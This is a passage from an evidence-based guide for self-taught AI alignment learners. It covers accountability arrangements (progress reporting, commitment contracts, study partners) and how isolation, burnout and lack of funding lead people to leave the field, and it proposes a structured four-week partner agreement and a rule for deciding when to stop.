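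The real effect may be smaller, because disappointing results often go unpublished. When Harkin and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the average effect fell to 0.19, although they note that this correction can overcorrect when studies differ as much as these did. The average was 0.33 in the 70 experiments with at least 35 people per group.

Programs had an average effect of 0.47 when people reported their progress to someone, 0.55 when they monitored it in public, and 0.19 when they kept it to themselves. The average effect was also larger when people wrote their progress down (0.43) than when they didn't (0.29).

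These figures favor a partner or a public log over a private notebook, but they come from comparisons between different experiments. Someone who reports her blood pressure to a nurse may also get advice, and the advice may be what helps. Harkin and colleagues call for experiments that directly compare reporting with not reporting.

What people monitored also mattered:

| What people monitored | Effect on their behavior | Effect on the outcome |
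|---|---|---|
| Behavior, such as snacking | 0.79 | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| The outcome, such as weight | 0.17 (could be chance) | 0.62 |

If a learner reports how many hours she worked, she will probably work more hours, but she may not get better results. Reporting only results has a different drawback, because an experiment's success depends partly on luck. She could instead report something that she controls and another person can check, such as "I ran the probe on shuffled labels and got 50%."

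A partner can also make her look at information she would rather avoid. Harkin and colleagues discuss "the ostrich problem", people's tendency not to check how they are doing when they might not like the answer. In one experiment they describe, dieters tasted chocolates and either left the wrappers on the table or threw them into a wastebasket already half full of wrappers. Those who left them on the table ate fewer chocolates. A learner who lists her failed runs where her partner can see them similarly keeps them in view.

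Monitoring can also backfire. In another study, people who used a meter to track their ultraviolet exposure spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one.

### Announcing a goal

Announcing a goal might reduce the effort people put into it. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues tested this in *When Intentions Go Public* (2009) with German students who wanted to become psychologists or lawyers. The students wrote down or rated something they intended to do for their studies. An experimenter read the responses of half the students. The others believed that nobody would read their responses, or that nobody would connect the responses with them.

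| Who took part | What the researchers measured | Intention ignored | Intention noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days in the next week on which they said they had acted on a plan | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 law students | Minutes spent solving practice cases | 45.7 | 41.5 |
| 29 students who wanted to be clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching a therapy video | 34.2 | 29.5 |

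Gollwitzer and colleagues explain this with self-completion theory. People who want an identity, such as "lawyer", collect signs that they have it, and a sign counts for more when someone else has seen it. A student already feels a little more like a lawyer once someone else knows she intends to read law journals, so she has less need to read them. In a fourth experiment, 24 law students chose among pictures of a judge in five sizes to show how much they felt like a jurist. Those who had told a group about their intentions chose larger pictures than those who had not.

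The experiments were small, and two of the three differences in the table only just reached significance. For the video, the researchers used a test that only looks for a difference in one direction. The most striking result, an 11-minute gap in how long students watched the video, came from just 13 strongly committed students. There was hardly any difference among less committed students. When experiments this small find an effect, they often exaggerate it.

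Later research hasn't settled the question. Glessmer (2025), in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, looked for follow-up studies and found no clear answer. Susewind and Walkowitz (2020), in *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion*, tested the same theory on good deeds. In their first experiment, 180 students chose which improvements to student life to support. Those who chose measures that helped others were less helpful afterwards if an experimenter had read their choices aloud than if they had sealed them in an envelope. A second, larger experiment found the same effect. These results support the theory but aren't a replication, because the students had already done something good rather than announced a plan.

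Findings about motivation don't always replicate. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality* records a failed 2026 replication of a study on a related technique, in which people imagine reaching a goal and then think about the obstacles.

Even if Gollwitzer and colleagues are right, their result doesn't count against weekly reports. The experimenter only noticed the students' intentions, without agreeing to help or setting a deadline. A learner who posts "I'm going to become an alignment researcher" is in a similar position, because her friends can congratulate her at once and nobody will follow up. If she tells one person, "I'll send you the result with shuffled labels on Friday", she gets very little credit until she sends it.

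### Staking money on it

In a commitment contract, a person agrees to lose something if she breaks a promise to herself. On the website stickK, for example, people can stake money on reaching a goal and choose a referee to confirm their reports. They can also choose to have the money go to an organization they oppose if they fail.

Royer, Stehr and Sydnor tested such contracts in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (2012), an experiment with 1,000 employees of a large company. For a month, some employees received $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week. They went more often, but the payments alone had at best a modest lasting effect. When the payments ended, the researchers let half of these employees stake their own money on continuing to exercise. The group that got this offer showed a lasting change. This is good evidence because the offer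 was made at random and the comparison includes everyone who turned it down.

Messy Matters' *Smoking Sticks and Carrots* describes a trial that shows why it matters to count people who turn down an incentive scheme. Smokers in one group could risk $150 of their own money for a chance to win $650 by quitting. Only 14% accepted, but 52% of those quit. They may have been the smokers most determined to quit anyway, so their success rate is weak evidence that the scheme helped. But the whole group, including the 86% who refused, still quit at a higher rate than smokers with no financial incentive.

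In another group, smokers could earn $800 for quitting without risking anything, and about 90% accepted. Of the people offered the contract, 14% signed it and 52% of those signers quit, so 7% of everyone offered it signed and quit. An offer that 90% of people accept would match that result if only 8% of those who accepted quit. A learner choosing an arrangement for a study group should therefore consider how many members will use it.

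Contracts can also harm people who overestimate their self-control. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that these people choose penalties too small to keep them going. Suppose a learner stakes $50 on finishing an online course. In week 4 she is exhausted, and 40 more hours of work seem worse than losing $50, so she quits and loses the money.

Staking money on a research result raises another problem, because the person who would lose the money usually also decides when the project is finished. If a researcher has to pay $200 unless her probe works by the end of the month, she has a financial reason not to run one more control. She would also lose the money if she dropped a bad project, even though dropping it is often the right decision. If she stakes money at all, it should be on sending her weekly report, whatever the report says.

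### Plans that nobody checks

A planning prompt takes much less effort. Before an online course starts, students are asked in a survey to describe when and how they will fit the work into their lives. *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses* reports that the prompt raised completion by 29% in three courses.

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, then tested planning prompts and other short exercises on a far larger scale, with about 250,000 students from nearly every country over two and a half years. They expected an easy success, according to Young (2020) in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*. The planning exercises made students more active in the first few weeks but didn't raise the share who finished. The researchers concluded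 that using such methods across many kinds of courses can make them about a tenth as effective on average.

One plausible reason is that nobody looked at the plans again, so a student who had planned to study on Tuesday evenings could stop in week 3 without anyone noticing. The study didn't test whether a partner would have helped, but it suggests that a learner shouldn't expect much from a plan she writes once and never discusses.

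It also gives her a reason to be careful with the other results here. Planning prompts had looked impressive in three courses, and Gollwitzer and colleagues' experiments were much smaller than the studies in those courses.

### Do people finish more courses in a group?

People who study at their own pace often don't finish. *How Knowledge Stock Exchanges can increase student success* reports that only 6.4% of people who took one online course without its optional group activity completed it, a rate similar to that of other large online courses. *Examining Procrastination Across Multiple Goal Stages* quotes a review that says people procrastinate more in such courses than in traditional classes.

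Courses that take a group through the material together often have much higher completion rates than self-paced courses, but they also attract different people. Suppose that 1,000 people click a button to join a free self-paced course, and 64 of them (6.4%) finish. Another course covers the same material with weekly discussions. It accepts the 50 applicants who seem most committed, and 40 of them (80%) finish. If half of those 50 would have finished the self-paced course too, the discussions account for only 30 of the 74 percentage points between the two rates.

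The same problem affects the group activity in the online course. Students proposed solutions to practical problems, then traded shares in the ones they thought were best. They chose whether to take part, and those keen enough to join an extra activity were probably more likely to finish the course anyway.

A randomized trial can avoid this. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* compared 84 disadvantaged students who got AI-supported online mentoring with 84 who didn't. Over eight weeks, the mentored students completed an average of 6.9 weekly check-ins, compared with 0.8 in the other group. They handed in 75% of their weekly plans on time, compared with 21% in the other group, and reached 69% of their weekly goals, compared with 40%.

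These differences are large, but they partly show that students in a check-in program check in more often. A student can also reach more of her weekly goals by setting easier ones. The students also had mentors, who may help in ways another beginner can't.

### What alignment learners do

In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant describes a six-week introductory course on AI safety built around a single book. A small group met every week and continued its arguments on Discord between meetings. Each participant also had an accountability partner who checked every week that they had done the reading. The writer had mostly studied alone before and found it much easier to stay disciplined when somebody expected them to arrive prepared.

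This is one account by someone who finished the course and liked it. The partners also only had to check whether someone had read a chapter, which takes a minute. Checking whether an experiment supports a researcher's claim takes much longer.

Hobbhahn recommends working with other people because it is motivating and collaborators can find each other's mistakes. He says this can range from a short monthly call to very close collaboration. The learner will usually have to find collaborators herself, since most researchers don't say publicly what they are working on. He suggests that she search the forums for related posts and then say openly that she is looking for someone to work with.

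Other people use shared work sessions, where two learners join a video call, say what they plan to do, and then work in silence for an hour. In 1983, Charles Bond and Linda Titus combined 241 studies on how the presence of others affects people's work. People were slightly faster at simple tasks and slightly slower at complex ones, so a shared session may be better for labeling 200 statements than for tracking down a difficult bug. But learners hold these sessions mainly to get themselves to start, and the studies didn't measure whether company helps with that.

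Neel Nanda once tried to write a blog post every day for a month because perfectionism kept him from publishing anything. With a daily deadline, he had to publish posts before he could polish them. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, says the posts helped start the field of mechanistic interpretability and led to Nanda meeting his partner.

People tell this story because Nanda became well known, and there are no similar interviews with people whose daily posts led nowhere. Nanda says his success is mostly luck, though he thinks people can give themselves more chances to be lucky. His method suits someone who finishes work and is afraid to show it. Someone who publishes too quickly should probably wait longer before posting, because one day isn't enough to test an experiment properly and write it up.

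Hobbhahn recommends a slower version. From the start of a project, he plans to publish a post that answers his research question, even if it only says that he tried several things and none worked. This makes it easier to admit a negative result, because publishing one still counts as finishing the project.

Learners often call all of this "working in public", but other people see different things:

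| What others see | Example | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An intention | "I'm starting a career in AI safety!" | It may reduce effort a little, but the experiments are small |
| Progress | "I ran the control I promised. It gave 50%." | It probably helps, judging mostly by health programs |
| A result | A post about what she tried and what she found | Researchers recommend it, but there is little evidence from trials |

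### How these arrangements fail

Partners are often too nice. For example, a learner might report that her probe reached 90%, and her partner might reply, "Amazing!" She now feels more confident, although nobody has looked at her evidence. Two beginners can exchange praise like this for months, and they may find it harder to criticize each other as they become friends.

Groups also fall apart as members quit, and pairs are especially fragile, even when both people are fairly reliable. If each member independently has a 10% chance of quitting in any given week, the chance that both members of a pair remain after eight weeks is 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. In a group of six, the chance that at least two people remain is 81%. But a larger group has less time for each person's work, so its members may only ever discuss papers.

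People who keep a public log tend to fill it with things that are easy to show. Here are two entries about the same week:

| An entry that looks productive | An entry someone can check |
|---|---|
| Day 34 of 100! Six hours on my probe today, three papers read, and the new plots look great. | Probe: 90%. A classifier that sees only the text: 87%. I had said I needed a gap of at least 5 points, so this doesn't count as a success. |

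The entry on the left will probably get more likes. It may also lead the learner to choose work she can post about every day, such as making new plots, instead of spending two days checking whether the old ones are right.

Other people stop posting because they are afraid of being wrong in public. A learner who believes a future employer will read her log may leave out the failed runs that readers most need to see. Posting can also make mistakes harder to correct. Gollwitzer and colleagues mention earlier research in which people tried to act consistently with what they had said in public. That is useful if she said she would work every morning, but harmful if she mistakenly said that her probe detects lies.

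She can avoid most of this by showing unfinished work to only one or two people and publishing it after they have looked for flaws. She loses the comments strangers might have made on early drafts, but few beginners get many of those.

### A four-week agreement for two people

Two learners could agree on the following rules. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement, but it has both people write down their progress and report it to someone, and both practices were associated with larger effects in Harkin and colleagues' review.

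- By Thursday evening, each person sends the other one page. It contains one claim, the number or plot behind it, the prediction made before the run, and the code.
- Before Friday's call, each person reruns the other's code, or enough of it to reproduce one number.
- On the call, each person has to ask: "What else could have produced this number, and how did you rule it out?" The other has to name at least two possibilities.
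- Anyone without a result sends a page on what went wrong. If someone misses two Thursdays, the agreement ends.
- After four weeks, each person publishes a short post, whatever the result. Then the agreement ends, unless both want to start a new one.

Reading a page, rerunning some code and talking for 45 minutes takes each partner two or three hours a week. The partners can work on different topics, but each should be able to run the other's code on an ordinary computer.

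For the learner with the probe, the four weeks might go like this:

| Week | What she sends | How she answers his question | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The replication got 91%, against 92% in the paper | "The labels could have leaked, but shuffling them gave 50%. Or it could be the wording. I haven't ruled that out." | Trains a classifier on the text alone |
| 2 | The text-only classifier got 86% | "Certain words, or the length of the statements. I haven't separated them." | Compares the true and false statements |
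| 3 | False statements are two words longer on average. With equal lengths, the probe gets 74% and the text-only classifier 57% | "Other differences in wording, which might explain part of the 74%. Or luck, but five seeds gave similar results." | Writes it up |
| 4 | A two-page draft | "This dataset might be unusual. I only tried one." | Adds that sentence and publishes |

Her partner only had to refuse to move on until she had named a second explanation, which he could do without knowing about the length problem. She should still send the draft to someone more experienced, in case she and her partner both missed something.

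The four-week limit makes it easier for her to ask hard questions, and either of them can leave when it ends without explaining why. If the partnership had no end date, she might go easy on him to keep it pleasant, or stop replying when she got bored.

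## What does isolation do to motivation, and who gives up?

When a four-week partnership ends, a learner may go back to working by herself for months. How hard that is depends on what she lacks. Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or less close company, than one wants, so a person can feel lonely in a busy office, or work alone all day, see friends in the evening and feel fine. A learner with a loving family and plenty of friends may still know nobody who can tell her whether her experiment makes sense.

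These problems need different remedies. A desk in a shared office gives her company, but it won't make her less lonely if she never gets to know anyone there. It also won't settle her doubts about a probe if everyone else there designs websites.

Inspiring Workplaces' *Navigating eco-anxiety and burnout* describes sustainability workers who had colleagues but nobody who understood their work. They were often the only person in their organization doing it, and the people around them were less worried about the climate. Many felt isolated, and some people in this position left their jobs. The account comes from interviews on a company's blog, so it can't show how common this is.

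### How working alone could wear someone down

Suppose a learner takes six weeks to find her padding bug. On a team, somebody would probably notice when she found it. Working alone, she has only a probe that gets the same 91% the paper reported, and her friends see no difference between this week and the last.

She may also blame her own ability for the six weeks, because she hasn't watched colleagues lose a month to a bug. When she doubts the whole project, she has no colleague to tell her in five minutes whether anyone would use such a probe, so she can return to the question every night for weeks.

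She may also work too many hours. She has no colleagues whose going home at six would remind her to stop, and if she believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, an evening off may feel irresponsible.

Jozdien, the commenter on Hobbhahn's post, expected to contribute something original early and got discouraged, but still found the attempt useful. Afterwards Jozdien thought about what makes alignment hard and chose a problem to work on. Jozdien now thinks beginners should plan to spend a while building skills. With that plan, the same few months would have counted as progress. Hobbhahn worries that people who have a bad experience with independent research won't want to contribute to the field again.

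Priyanka Carr and Gregory Walton (2014) tested whether feeling part of a group affects how long people persist. In their experiments, people met briefly and then each worked alone in a room on a difficult puzzle. Carr and Walton told some of them that they were working on it "together" and gave them a tip that seemed to come from another participant. The others got a tip from the experimenters. Those who thought they were working together kept going roughly 50% longer. This suggests that a learner could get some of the benefit of company from people she rarely sees, but the puzzle took only minutes, so the result doesn't show that a friendly message would keep her going for a year.

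### The 2026 survey

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on AI safety, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes. He told 80,000 Hours that between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They chose the problems they had experienced from a list, and the median person chose six. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, puts the number of respondents at about 80 and also gives figures for the less common problems:

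| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor feelings | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

More than half (52%) said such problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

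Loneliness was about half as common as trouble switching off. But the published results don't separate people who work alone from people with colleagues, so they can't show whether loneliness was more common among those who work alone.

The respondents also selected themselves. The invitation on the EA Forum asked for volunteers for a survey about "psychological challenges", which probably appealed most to people who had some. Suppose that 20% of people in these fields have considered leaving, and that they are three times as likely as the others to answer. They would then make up 43% of the respondents, close to the 45% that Greenberg found. Selection can also lower the figure. Greenberg invited people who had already left, but many of them no longer read the forum.

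It is also hard to say whether 59% is high, because surveys measure burnout differently. Faunalytics' *Identifying And Mitigating Burnout In Animal Advocacy* describes a standard questionnaire with 16 questions about exhaustion, cynicism and how effective people feel at work, whereas Greenberg's respondents only had to tick the word. In a survey of technology workers by Lenny's Newsletter, 44.67% said they were at least moderately burned out, and Lenny's Newsletter (2026) reports that burnout rose by 11 points the next year. *Poll Finds Many Young Workers Feeling Stressed, Isolated* gives a figure of 67%, but counts anyone with a single symptom in the past month, such as low energy. Mongabay's *The emotional price of conservation work* (2026) cites a large survey in which more than a quarter of conservationists had moderate to severe psychological distress, with women and people early in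 their careers most at risk. Greenberg's respondents may therefore be no more burned out than other people in demanding jobs.

### Isolated among colleagues

The respondents to a smaller survey were more like solo learners. Of the 37, all in Australia and New Zealand, 20 didn't yet work in AI safety but hoped to. Of the 36 who said how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career, 14 answered "often" or "always", 12 "sometimes" and 10 "rarely" or "never". The organizer had interviewed 35 people beforehand and said many of the interviews had "a tinge of sadness".

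Moving to where other researchers work doesn't always prevent isolation or burnout. In the summer of 2026, participants in the Generator Residency worked at Constellation, a center that hosts people from many of the main AI safety organizations. One participant later wrote that some residents had felt isolated and that burnout was fairly common. A resident who had been about to make a major life change for AI safety burned out quickly and moved back toward a more conventional career.

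That resident had company but too little distance from the field. People at Constellation talked about AI safety over lunch, and many went home to housemates who also worked on it. A learner far from any research center lacks those lunches, but she can stop work and talk to people outside the field. The resident admitted that the residency was unusually intense and that the problem might be smaller than it seemed from there.

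### How many people stay?

No study seems to have followed people who taught themselves alignment research and counted how many were still doing it a year later. The available figures come from mentored programs, whose participants had already passed a demanding selection process.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of about 157 (46%) answered. Of those 72, 78% were still working on alignment, including 29% who did so independently. If everyone who didn't answer had left the field, only 36% of alumni would still be in it, and if they had all stayed, 90% would be. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but people who have left have less reason to answer a survey from their old program, so 78% may be too high.

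A later survey, by MATS, has the same weakness. It got 123 responses in 2025, and between 83% and 100% of the respondents from each cohort worked at an AI safety organization. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results are an upper bound.

Staying in the field can also mean moving from one temporary position to another. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examines more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships and finds that over 10% went on to do another fellowship. MATS tracked 18 people for five months after they finished an extension of its program. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, three worked at established organizations and three were unemployed.

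### PhD students, remote workers and the self-employed

Studies that follow other people over time can show whether working alone comes before the trouble. The closest comparison is with PhD students, who also spend years on uncertain projects. Sanna Bergvall and colleagues (2024) used prescription records to follow PhD students in Sweden from before they started. The students' use of psychiatric medication rose during the PhD, and by the fifth year it was about 40% higher than before the PhD. It fell after that, when most had finished.

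This is better evidence than a survey, because the records include people who would never have answered one, and the rise began after students started their PhDs. PhD students in Sweden usually receive a salary, so lack of money is unlikely to explain all of the rise. But the records can't separate the effects of isolation from those of deadlines, poor supervision or worry about finding a job.

Differences between subjects are even harder to interpret. The Council of Graduate Schools tracked PhD students at American universities and found that 64% of those in engineering had finished within ten years, compared with 49% in the humanities. Isolation could contribute to this gap, since engineers usually work in laboratories and historians usually work alone, but engineers also tend to have better funding and job prospects.

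Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment on remote work with volunteers at the call center of Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, and used their birthdays to decide who would work from home four days a week. Over nine months, the home workers quit about half as often as those who stayed in the office. When the experiment ended and people could choose, about half of the home workers went back to the office, often because of loneliness.

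So being physically alone for most of the week made people less likely to quit, although it made some of them lonely. In a survey of office workers reported by Fortune (2022), a quarter said remote work had harmed their mental health, for reasons including loneliness and the blurred line between work and home. But the home workers at Ctrip had a salary and a clear task, went into the office every week, and had a manager who knew how many calls they had answered. A solo learner usually has none of these. If working alone makes her more likely to quit, physical isolation is probably not the main reason.

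The self-employed also lack a manager, but on average they are more satisfied with their work than employees are. Matthias Benz and Bruno Frey (2008) found this in surveys that followed people for years in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, even after allowing for income and hours. The self-employed were apparently more satisfied because they valued their independence. However, they have customers, who show that the work is worth something by paying for it.

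### Isolation or money?

People who are struggling often withdraw, so loneliness may result from their struggles rather than cause them. John Cacioppo and colleagues (2010) tested this by following 229 people in Chicago, aged 50 to 68 at the start, for five years. Those who were lonelier in one year tended to become more depressed afterwards, but depression didn't predict later loneliness. Other studies have found effects in both directions. If a learner is discouraged by a bad result and skips her study group for a month, she may well become lonelier and, as a result, more discouraged.

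Lack of money is the other obvious explanation for leaving. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is a rare first-hand account by rmoehn, a programmer in southern Japan who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. He calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. The researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months at $5,000 a month. Two funds then rejected rmoehn's applications, and he knew of no organization that would hire him remotely. A training camp accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to take part.

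He was also isolated, because he lived far from where alignment researchers work and, for family reasons, didn't want to move. He writes that people treated him well, and he organized a remote writing group, but he hadn't got to know the people who might have convinced the funds to support him. Isolation can therefore make someone leave even if it doesn't make them sad, because they never meet the people who could help them get funding.

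He also missed feedback. When he wrote software, he knew whether it worked, but research left him "full of doubt whether what I'm doing is useful". He thought more feedback could fix this, but getting it would have required time and relationships, and therefore money.

In the Australian and New Zealand survey, people also rated how much various things had held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely):

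| What held them back | Everyone (37) | People in technical work (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No well-paid local jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 |
| Lack of money, for example for unpaid study | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| Lack of good feedback | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.06 | 2.10 |

In the survey, people in technical work ranked mentorship above jobs and feedback above money, but the gaps were only a few tenths, which could easily be chance in a group this small. The survey asked what had slowed people down rather than why anyone had quit, and it didn't include people who had given up.

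After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS concluded that very selective hiring also keeps promising people out of the field. A capable learner who isn't isolated could still leave because nobody offers her a job. The evidence suggests that money and jobs account for at least as many departures as loneliness does, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

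### The people who left

People who give up seldom write about it, so the accounts a learner reads overrepresent people who stayed. Suppose 200 people start, 140 quit and 60 stay. If 5% of those who quit and 40% of those who stay write about their experience, she will find seven accounts by people who quit and 24 by people who stayed. She might conclude that about a quarter of people quit, when 70% did.

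The accounts that do exist aren't typical either. Someone who leaves on good terms and likes to write is more likely to publish one than someone who felt ashamed and stopped answering messages. rmoehn, for example, listed every project he had worked on, with dates. Most people who quit probably never decide to, but skip a week, then a month, and eventually realize they have stopped.

### What may help

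None of the following has had a proper trial with solo learners.

Someone who spent about three years in places with little or no relevant local community found online contact far worse than meeting in person but much better than nothing. A video call about once a month with the same few people helped most. In the MATS alumni survey, 82% said their peers provided a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One person who had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" said the connections made a huge difference. But another said the program left them feeling that they had no place in the field.

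**A shared office.** Another of the alumni joined a shared office for AI safety researchers and made friends in several organizations there. Someone who lives far from such an office can use an ordinary shared office, which still separates work from home and gives her a reason to stop at six. Ctrip's home workers went into the office once a week, so a day or two a week may be enough.

Neel Nanda recommends spending at most 200 hours on the basics, which would take a part-time learner 20 weeks at ten hours a week. That is slow, but she keeps her salary and colleagues, and a bad month does her much less harm. Joseph Raffiee and Jie Feng (2014) found that Americans who started a business while keeping their job, and only later went full time, were about a third less likely to give it up than those who quit their job first. The job itself may not explain the whole difference, because people who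 keep a job may be more careful, and they had time to drop bad ideas before going full time.

**Limits on work and news.** In the summary of Greenberg's interview, Rodriguez advises people who can't stop checking the news to choose a few reliable sources and read them at set times. This is harder for a learner in alignment, who can always justify checking the news as research. He also suggests replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need, such as a walk if she needs rest, which more work wouldn't provide.

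**Mental-health care.** Greenberg's respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking with friends or family were especially likely to rank them among the things that had helped most. People who felt better may have been readier to recommend whatever they had tried, so randomized trials provide stronger evidence. Christopher Masi and colleagues (2011) combined 20 randomized trials of ways to reduce loneliness and found a small average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The four trials that taught people to question their negative beliefs about how others saw them had an average effect of about 0.6, larger than that of programs that added social contact.

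Therapists often ask anxious people to consider the evidence for and against a worry. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this doesn't help someone who has already studied the evidence on AI risk and concluded it is serious. A learner can tell her therapist at the start that she wants help sleeping and stopping work, not a debate about AI. If she has slept badly or felt hopeless for several weeks, she should see a doctor rather than wait for the project to go better. If she has thoughts of harming herself, she needs help the same day.

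### A date for reconsidering

Someone learning alone can set a stopping rule for the whole attempt, as she would for a single project, and write it down when she starts, because in a bad week almost anything can look like a reason to quit. Her savings may set the date. If she has $15,000 and spends $2,500 a month, the money lasts six months. Finding a job might take three of those, so she should decide whether to continue by the end of month three.

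On that day she could ask herself:

- Has anyone outside my circle of friends checked or used something I made?
- Can I do things now that I couldn't do three months ago?
- Do I enjoy an ordinary day of this work, apart from what I hope it will lead to?
- Can I afford another three months, in money and in health?

If a researcher working alone is learning quickly but running out of money, she can go part-time. If she has money but has learned little, another three months of the same probably won't help, and she should change how she works or look for a mentor first. Rejection from a program shouldn't decide whether she continues, since most applicants are rejected. If she no longer likes the work, she can stop for that reason alone.

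### When leaving is a sound decision

The economist Steven Levitt (2021) set up a website where people who couldn't decide on a big change, such as quitting a job, could flip a virtual coin. People whose flip came up "change" were more likely to make the change, and six months later they reported being happier than people whose flip came up "don't change". The participants had chosen to visit the site, and only some of them answered the later questions. But the flips were random, so the result suggests that people who are undecided about a big change tend to wait too long.

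In a discussion of *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, someone who had left AI safety wished they had given up earlier. They were happy in a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and thought that pushing too many people into the field would make more of them suffer as they had. The field may lose some people who only needed another year, which is a reason to stay, but a learner can't tell in advance whether she is one of them, and she would bear the hardship of finding out.

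People can also leave solo research without leaving alignment. One experienced app developer spent two months taking AI safety courses and applied to SPAR partway through. While working on the application, he noticed that he couldn't get excited about reading and writing papers and would rather build tools for researchers. He still wanted to work in AI safety, as an engineer.

Looking back, rmoehn thought his biggest strategic mistake was aiming for results and a job from the start, instead of first spending two years on the basics of machine learning. He later added that projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, where he could have built experience and got to know the researchers. He could have earned money part-time, filled the gaps and tried again, but after four years of doing what he thought he should do, he wanted to do something he enjoyed. He planned to look for work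 in software, where he could tell if he was doing well. Within a year of announcing he was leaving, he was coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp.
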